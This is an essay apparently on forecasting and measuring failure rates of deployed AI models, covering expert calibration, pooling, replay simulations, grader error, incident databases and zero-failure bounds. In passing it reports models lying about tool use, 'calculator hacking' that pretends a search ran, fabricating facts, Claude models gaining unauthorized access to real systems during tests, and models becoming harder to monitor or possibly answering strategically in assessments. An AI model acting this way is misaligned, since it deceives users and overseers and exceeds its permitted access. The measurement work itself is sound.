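A discount factor calculated from 90% intervals may not suit an expert who gives quartiles. In a 1969 study by Alpert and Raiffa, a third of true values fell inside people's 50% ranges, when half should have. Under the normal model, this means the spread was too small by a factor of about 1.6, which gives a discount factor of only 2.5. Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the error varied so much between people and questions. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes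 the warning.

Experts might also change their answers if they know about the discount. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that if an analyst secretly tempers an expert's judgements, the two could end up on "the escalator to perdition", each adjusting to the other. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong answer, but believe most experts would want to be calibrated. An analyst could at least apply the discount openly and show the expert the resulting forecast.

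### Combining several experts

Bousquet's rule for independent experts adds their equivalent sample sizes. Ten experts whose priors are each worth 5 failures in 50,000 turns would together have a prior worth 50 failures in 500,000 turns. But if the experts have read the same reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are k experts, each of whose errors has variance v, and the average correlation between the errors of two experts is ρ. The variance of their average error is

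(v/k) · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Independent experts would have a variance of v divided by their number, so these k experts are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten experts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Even a thousand would count as less than two, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, ten experts count as 3.6.

Cooke and colleagues report that Kevin Wilson studied dependence in older expert panels and found very few experts with large error correlations. That is encouraging for panels recruited from different organizations. Members of one safety team probably share more of their information, and few teams have enough calibration questions to measure ρ well. With 14 questions, the estimated correlation between two independent experts would have a standard error of almost 0.3.

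An analyst can also pool the experts' distributions by averaging their probabilities, as Hemming and colleagues did. The pooled variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their means, so disagreement widens the pooled distribution. For example, if one expert's prior is worth 5 failures in 50,000 turns and another's is worth 5 in 12,500, their mean rates are 10 and 40 failures per 100,000 turns.

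| Method | Equivalent prior | Mean rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the sizes | 10 failures in 62,500 turns | 16 | 8.7 to 25 |
| Add, then adjust for ρ = 0.5 | 6.7 failures in 41,700 turns | 16 | 7.3 to 27 |
| Pool the distributions | about 1.6 failures in 6,300 turns | 25 | 4.9 to 64 |

Both versions of adding produce an interval that excludes the second expert's best estimate of 40. Adding treats the disagreement as random error that more opinions will average out. Pooling allows for the possibility that one of the experts is right and the other is wrong. (The equivalent prior for the pool is the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.)

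Averaging the experts' percentiles is simpler than pooling but can mislead badly. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies, while the equally weighted pool failed in only one.

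Pooling can also improve the best estimate. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts estimating how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across all of Cooke and colleagues' studies, the error of averaged medians was typically 1.46 times that of the medians of equally weighted pools.

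Pooling corrects much of the experts' overconfidence if their narrow intervals are in different places. The Skua group's intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, so also dividing the group's equivalent sample size by 12 would correct for overconfidence twice. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* compares several other ways of combining people's intervals, all of which reduced miscalibration to some degree.

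This correction disappears when the experts agree. If ten colleagues all give a prior worth 5 failures in 50,000 turns, the pooled prior is worth the same and is as overconfident as each of theirs. The analyst should then discount it like a single expert's forecast. Dividing by a factor of 12 would make the ten opinions together worth about 0.4 failures in 4,200 turns.

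## How well can the failure rates of deployed AI be measured and predicted?

The discount factors for engineers came from calibration questions. An AI developer can write such questions too, because some chatbot failures happen often enough to count. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. During two weeks of March 2026, the rarest occurred in 2.2 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4, a ChatGPT model, and the most common in 322. A sample of 700,000 turns, about the size of theirs, would contain some 15 failures of the rarest kind and more than 2,000 of the most common.

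### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict these rates, using a method called Deployment Simulation. They take real conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader labels the replies, and the share it labels as failures is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real traffic so the researchers can compare the two rates.

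The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

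The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 turns. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
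| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

### Do the simulations beat an assumption of no change?

Across all three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

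The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories for disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's older test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, predicted 7 correctly. Including the other kinds of misbehaviour lowers the simulation's score to 84%. These predictions are useful to a team deciding whether to release a model, because an assumption of no change can't predict a direction.

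Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would forecast the size of the rates better than the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the comparison had looked more favourable to the simulation, partly because a transcription error had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

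The simulation did better than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasizes the first group because large changes matter most for risk. However, nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and picking the ones that did is bound to make the assumption of no change look bad.

### How many failures is a simulated forecast worth?

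OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so half the forecasts were within that factor of the measured rate. An analyst can convert this into an equivalent sample size in the same way as an engineer's hit rate. If the errors are normal on a log scale with standard deviation σ, half of them are smaller than 0.674σ. This gives

σ = ln 1.5/0.674 ≈ 0.60.

A gamma prior worth *a* failures has a log-scale spread of about 1/√a, so

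a ≈ 1/0.60² ≈ 2.8.

The forecast is therefore worth about three observed failures, however many conversations the team simulates. Suppose a simulation of 200,000 turns produces 200 failures. Entering these as real data would give a prior of 200 failures in 200,000 turns, with a relative standard deviation of 7%. Past forecasts have usually missed by much more than that, so 3 failures in 3,000 turns is a better description of what the simulation tells the analyst. Simulating ten times as many turns would reduce the random error in the count, but not the differences between the simulation and real use. (If the simulation produces only one or two failures, the random error is large too and the prior should be worth less than three.)

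The large misses are a reason to give the forecasts even less weight. With σ = 0.60, an error as large as the one for calculator hacking should happen about once in two million forecasts, but it happened once in 60. The size of such errors doesn't affect the median but strongly affects the root-mean-square error, which leads to quite different weights for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Root-mean-square log error | Equivalent failures |
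|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all categories | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| Simulation, without calculator hacking | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| No change, all categories | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| No change, without calculator hacking | 0.73 | 1.9 |

One category in 20 determines which forecast deserves more weight. A team can't tell beforehand which forecast will be the bad one, so it seems safer to use the figures for all categories.

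The calculator-hacking forecast also shows how much harm the extra weight can do. A prior equivalent to 3 failures at 1.7 per 100,000 turns adds about 176,000 imaginary turns. After 100,000 real turns with 35 failures, the posterior mean would be only 13.7 per 100,000. A prior equivalent to 1.3 failures would give 20.6, and one equivalent to half a failure would give 27.4. All three are too low, partly because the forecast was low, and dividing the same number of imaginary failures by a smaller rate gives more imaginary turns.

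### Could the weight be higher?

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the software used to run the model. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The simulation had improved by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations matched the measured rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2. If that were the only source of error, a forecast would carry as much weight as about 14 observed failures. But the test compared simulated and measured rates for the same model and the same conversations, so it leaves out any change in how people use a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation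 too much.

Correcting a consistent bias might also help. All five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low. For harassment, the measured rate was 1.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 1.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.7 times for GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two ratios would have given about 68 per 100,000 turns, close to the measured 63. The same correction would have failed for violent wrongdoing, where the ratios were 1.4, 4.0 and 1.0. Three releases are too few to tell which biases will last.

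Failure rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A prior for the failure rate of GPT-5.4 should therefore specify the period it covers.

People outside OpenAI have to forecast from poorer data. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. An outside team's forecast should therefore get less weight, but it would still help show which failures are common.

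### Extrapolating to larger numbers of queries

A simulation can't count failures too rare to appear in it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from prompts that have not yet caused a failure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies vary at random, so a prompt that it refuses once might still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, measure it for a small set of prompts, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones.

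The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the scores against how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often fall close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, which differ by a factor of 1.5. Extending the line by dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 6.1 and 4.1. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have about a 0.2% chance of producing the failure, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

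Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from Anthropic, using computer-generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast the share of requests that would have a high chance of getting the key information, in cases where no test request had done so. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average. If those errors are roughly normal on a log scale, the forecast carries about as much information as half an observed failure.

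These results assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, which is unlikely once real attackers adapt to a model. The largest extrapolations went from about 100 prompts to 100,000, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more basic problem when they applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models tested. They attribute this to dangerous kinds of prompt that are too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 is of such a kind, a test of 900 prompts has about a 9% chance of including one, but 90,000 later prompts will contain about nine. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and nothing in the test reveals the error.

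Other methods make rare failures more common during testing and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from a version of a model altered to be less safe, then reweight them to match the original. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, when ordinary sampling would usually produce no failures. This gives the risk for one prompt, so an analyst still needs to know how often users send prompts like it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate risk over a whole population of prompts, but the population is artificial. They warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

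### What does the grader count?

When failures are rare, even a very accurate grader can get the rate badly wrong. If the true rate is r, the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, the measured rate is

r · s + (1 − r) · f.

Suppose 5 turns in 100,000 are failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000. Per 100,000 turns, it would flag about 4.5 real failures and 10 harmless turns, giving a measured rate of 14.5, almost three times the true one. Grading more traffic would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

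Real graders make such mistakes. In a test of GPT-5.5 on difficult prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies seemed to fall from 94% to 87%. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

The good results for Deployment Simulation don't rule out this kind of error. The same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes would raise or lower both rates together. The comparison shows that OpenAI can predict how often its grader will flag replies. A safety team that asks experts about true failures should first have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged turns to estimate s and f. For a rare failure, the unflagged sample has to be very large, because nearly all unflagged turns are harmless.

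Some graders also need to read the model's written reasoning, for example to tell whether it had identified a "fact" as false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model reveals less of its reasoning, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate stays the same.

### Why incident databases don't give failure rates

Public databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. They cover many companies and kinds of harm but rarely record how much people used each system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a count of incidents depends on three things: how often use leads to harm, how much use there is, and how likely someone is to report the harm.

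If λ is the failure rate, t is the exposure and d is the chance that a failure is recorded in the database, the expected number of records is λ · t · d. Even when t is known, we can only estimate the product of λ and d from the records. For example, 12 records from a million conversations would mean about 120 failures if one in ten is recorded, and 1,200 if one in a hundred is. Updating a gamma prior with the 12 records would give a fairly precise posterior for the rate of recorded incidents, λ · d, but not for the failure rate.

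Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general news stories from one database, they were left with one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025. They also estimated the number of conversations from usage figures and OpenAI's statistics.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed, from database records | 1 | 4 |
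| Conversations seeking support (estimated) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (estimated) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The recorded harm quadrupled while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. The rates are rough and probably too high, because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and come from its responses in especially challenging conversations. The trend is more credible than the rates themselves if the errors were similar in both years.

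Database entries are also hard to count. In a second database, an automated count of the harm from the same problem rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because two entries each summarized many cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, states that it counts reports rather than distinct failures. Its coders' agreement about what had gone wrong was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, below the usual standard for firm conclusions.

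Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent incidents from large, English-speaking companies, so a developer may appear often simply because it is well known.

Developers have much better records of their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes, but outsiders usually can't see them. New laws will help only a little. The EU requires some providers to report serious incidents, and California requires the same of a few frontier developers, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in either law to publish the reports. For now, a public database can supply a minimum number of incidents and examples of failures that a team had not thought of, but it's a poor source of calibration questions about failure rates because it lacks the denominator and the detection rate.

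### Calibration questions and the forecast to beat

The best calibration questions are about failures that a developer already counts in its own traffic with a fixed grader. A team could ask its experts, "How many of the next 100,000 sampled turns will the grader label as fabricated facts?" The answer would be about 322 at GPT-5.4's rate, give or take 18 from chance alone, so a large miss would reflect the expert's error. A question about self-harm would need a larger sample, because the team would expect only about 4 failures in 100,000 turns and could learn little about the expert from a count of 2 or 6.

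The experts should see the previous model's failure rates before they answer, because their forecasts need to be more accurate than reusing those rates. For GPT-5.4, reusing the old rates gave a median error of about a factor of 1.5, the same as the simulation's, and took no extra work. If an expert's root-mean-square log error is larger than 0.76, the team would do better to use the old rate as the prior mean, with a weight of fewer than two failures. An expert whose forecasts are no more accurate than the old rates might still be good at predicting which rates will rise, so the team should score that separately.

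One change to the model or the grader can move several failure rates at once, so twenty categories for one release are not twenty independent tests. A team therefore needs questions from several releases. It also has to keep the old grader and sampling rules running until the questions are resolved, or it will lose the comparison, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

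## What is known about AI safety staff as forecasters of failures?

No AI developer appears to have published its safety staff's forecasts of failure or incident rates along with scores for their accuracy. The closest example is OpenAI's set of registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, but a simulation produced those numbers. The researchers wrongly predicted that the simulation would forecast the size of the rates more accurately than an assumption of no change.

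One prediction is very little evidence of how well safety staff forecast, so an analyst can't tell whether they are any better calibrated than the overconfident engineers in the aircraft study. The remaining evidence is indirect. Some experts have estimated AI risks, but nobody has compared their estimates with outcomes. Other experts' forecasts about AI have been scored, but they weren't forecasts of failure rates.

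### Expert estimates in AI risk models

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked cybersecurity experts how much language models would help criminals. The researchers told the experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without a model. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of tests for AI models, and estimated the group's chance of success if each puzzle was the hardest its model could solve.

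These questions concern a parameter of a risk model. Nobody will count how often such a group succeeds with such a model, so the experts' answers can't be checked against outcomes.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Seven stayed to the end, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two separate groups and had about 15 minutes per puzzle. The table shows the final estimates of the five who answered for every puzzle, three in Group A and two in Group B.

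| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle. Discussion within each group didn't bring the two groups closer together. For the fourth puzzle, the gap between their average estimates grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

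This is a warning for a safety team, which is usually one such group. The pilot asked for single probabilities without ranges, so an analyst could judge the uncertainty only from the spread of the answers. A beta prior with mean m and variance v has an equivalent sample size of

m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Group A's answers for the hardest puzzle were 70%, 70% and 75%, which would give a prior equivalent to about 360 attempts. Adding Group B's two answers reduces that to about 8 attempts.

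SaferAI's later method removed some of the ambiguity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) specifies that a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Experts follow the IDEA protocol, as in the aircraft study. Each expert's range covers only their uncertainty about the parameter, so an analyst fitting a prior should not subtract random variation from it.

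The researchers also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. He was clearly reading carefully, but a reviewer can spot a planted error without being able to make accurate estimates himself.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the method to model a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. That is discouraging for forecasts of failure rates, which can also differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

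The researchers had no outcomes to check the estimates against, so they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. The researchers note that the whole group could still be far from the truth, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The 22 experts at a 2026 workshop left the main questions about elicitation open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted experts who understand both AI and the field at risk, but considered them very scarce. They were also unsure whether superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, could judge something as technical as the effect of one AI capability on one step of an attack.

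The workshop found no way to validate a complete model of a catastrophe that has never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of it, for example by comparing an expert's estimate for one step with the result of a randomized trial of how much an AI model helps novices. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also lists calibrated expert judgement as work still to be done.

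### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are expensive, and a single SaferAI risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the ransomware study also tried simulated experts. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did. They sometimes predicted that a model that could solve a harder task would help less, which makes no sense because that model could solve the easier tasks too.

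Agreement with human experts is a weak test when nobody knows whether the humans are right. In an earlier comparison, SaferAI's simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups and disagreed with the other. Five personas of one model are also unlikely to make independent errors. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, they would count as about 1.1 independent experts.

Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since a language model would be estimating the risks of systems like itself. They warn that more capable models might recognize when they are taking part in an assessment and give biased or strategic answers.

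Scores on real questions would be better evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than AI bots in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. One of those differences could have been due to chance, and models have improved a lot since then. Some studies have found that language models match superforecasters, but those studies tested the models on questions that had already resolved, so information about the answers may have leaked into the test. A developer could avoid most of this problem by asking simulated experts to forecast its failure counts before it collects them.

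### How have AI experts' other forecasts turned out?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

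| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. These errors are probably closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on every question.

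Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend. This fits the GPT-5.4 data, where the previous model's failure rates were also hard to beat as predictions.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts of serious AI incidents would have the same problem, since someone who always predicts no incident can keep an excellent score until one happens. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Scoring safety staff on common failures may therefore do little to show whose forecasts of rare catastrophes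 an analyst should trust.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, including 57 industry professionals. No accuracy scores for the whole panel appear to be public.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If safety staff were similar, pooling their distributions would produce a prior with about twice the variance of a typical expert's, and so about half the equivalent failures.

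All of these forecasts are about what AI can do. They don't show whether staff would forecast too many failures or too few, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes on a given task, but users may also give it harder tasks.

### What staff can see

Safety staff have an advantage over outside panels because they can read private logs and learn about near misses. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Staff later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others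 as serious.

An outsider who knew only the number of incidents could not have estimated a rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is fewer than 1 per 100 million. The smaller set contained cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the larger one contained many other kinds of activity. Staff can better judge which set matches the deployment they are forecasting. They would also know that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. Because of this shared cause, an analyst should probably count the four as little more than one independent failure.

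However, colleagues who read the same logs have the same gaps in their knowledge. If ten staff members had based their forecasts on the first search, none of them would have known about the fourth incident, and averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

### A stake in the answer, and power over it

A staff forecast may help decide whether a model is released, and the forecasters have an interest in that decision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outside scientists stand to gain much less than company employees from faster AI development. Employees who want a release to go ahead have a reason to forecast few failures, while a safety team that wants more time or a larger budget has a reason to forecast many. We can't tell which bias is stronger without scored forecasts.

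Staff can also change the rate they are forecasting. Suppose they predict 40 failures per 100,000 turns, the company fixes the fault, and the measured rate is 5. The forecast was useful, but under a simple scoring rule it would count as a large error. An analyst can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming the company releases the model unchanged and one assuming it fixes the fault, then scoring only the forecast whose assumption came true.

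That still leaves a biased record, because it omits models the company didn't release. Suppose two models would each produce 20 failures per 100,000 turns, and staff forecast 10 for one and 40 for the other. If the company releases only the model with the lower forecast, the record will contain a single forecast that was half the true rate. The staff will look too optimistic, even though they overestimated the other model's rate. Another weakness of incident counts is that staff who run the monitoring also influence how many incidents the company detects.

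### A risk judgement that outsiders could not fully test

Companies often express their staff's risk judgements in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about risk are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove.

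Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the overall risk low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

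The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, but they relied on the company's own account, so any incident its staff had failed to find would also have been missing from the reviewers' evidence. An analyst should therefore not add the two opinions together as if they were independent.

METR had much better access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But after seeing extensive private data, it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

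An analyst can't turn even a well-supported judgement that risk is "low" into a gamma prior without also asking the staff how many failures they expect, over what exposure, and how uncertain they are.

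## What can an expert's prior do when no failure has been observed?

Some of the failures that most worry safety staff have never happened, as far as anyone knows. An analyst can still update a prior with exposure that produced no failures, but the result depends heavily on the expert's number of equivalent failures, which is hard to determine from a forecast.

### Updating with zero failures

After an exposure t with no failures, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes Gamma(a, b + t). The mean falls from a/b to a/(b + t), but a stays at the expert's value. The relative standard deviation is 1/√a, so it also stays the same however large t gets.

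The table shows three experts who all expect 1 failure per 10 million conversations. The means are rates per 10 million conversations.

| Expert's prior | Mean before | After 10 million clean conversations | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 failures in 5 million | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 1 failure in 10 million | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 failures in 50 million | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

When t is much larger than b, the mean is close to a/t, so it still depends on the equivalent failures but hardly at all on the expert's forecast of the rate.

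This makes the discount factor for overconfidence risky. Dividing the third expert's prior by 12 leaves about 0.42 failures in 4.2 million conversations. After 100 million clean conversations, the mean is 0.04 failures per 10 million conversations instead of 0.33, so a correction meant to be cautious makes the system look eight times safer. If no failures have occurred, it seems wiser to keep a at 1 or more.

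### The 3/n rule

An analyst can also ask what a clean record shows without any expert. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A flat prior on the rate, Gamma(1, 0), gives the same bound, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n.

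AI researchers already use this rule to plan tests. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, needs a few hundred runs without damage to show that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact version for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It needs 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, or 77 episodes if one fails.

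Suppose a company would tolerate a certain failure no more than once in 10 million conversations. To support the claim that the failure is that rare, it needs 3 × 10 million, or 30 million, conversations without the failure. A popular chatbot could supply them after release, but a team deciding whether to release a model would have to simulate them.

Someone also has to check the conversations for failures. If monitoring detects a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so a monitor that catches half of them doubles the number of conversations needed to 60 million. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise 3,000 false alarms in 30 million conversations, and staff would have to rule out each one before reporting that no failures were found.

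An expert could instead supply the claim before the team runs any tests. A prior worth 1 failure in 30 million conversations puts 95% probability on a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. An expert who holds this prior is claiming to know as much as the team would learn from 30 million conversations without a failure.

A more modest prior saves less testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, they need 915 trials without harm when an unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 trials, and 92,097 when it would do so once in 10,000. These numbers match a comparison with a safe model that causes harm half as often as the unsafe one. By the same formula, a regulator who starts 90% confident that the model is safe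 would still need about 48,000 trials at the once-in-10,000 rate.

### The classic argument about software

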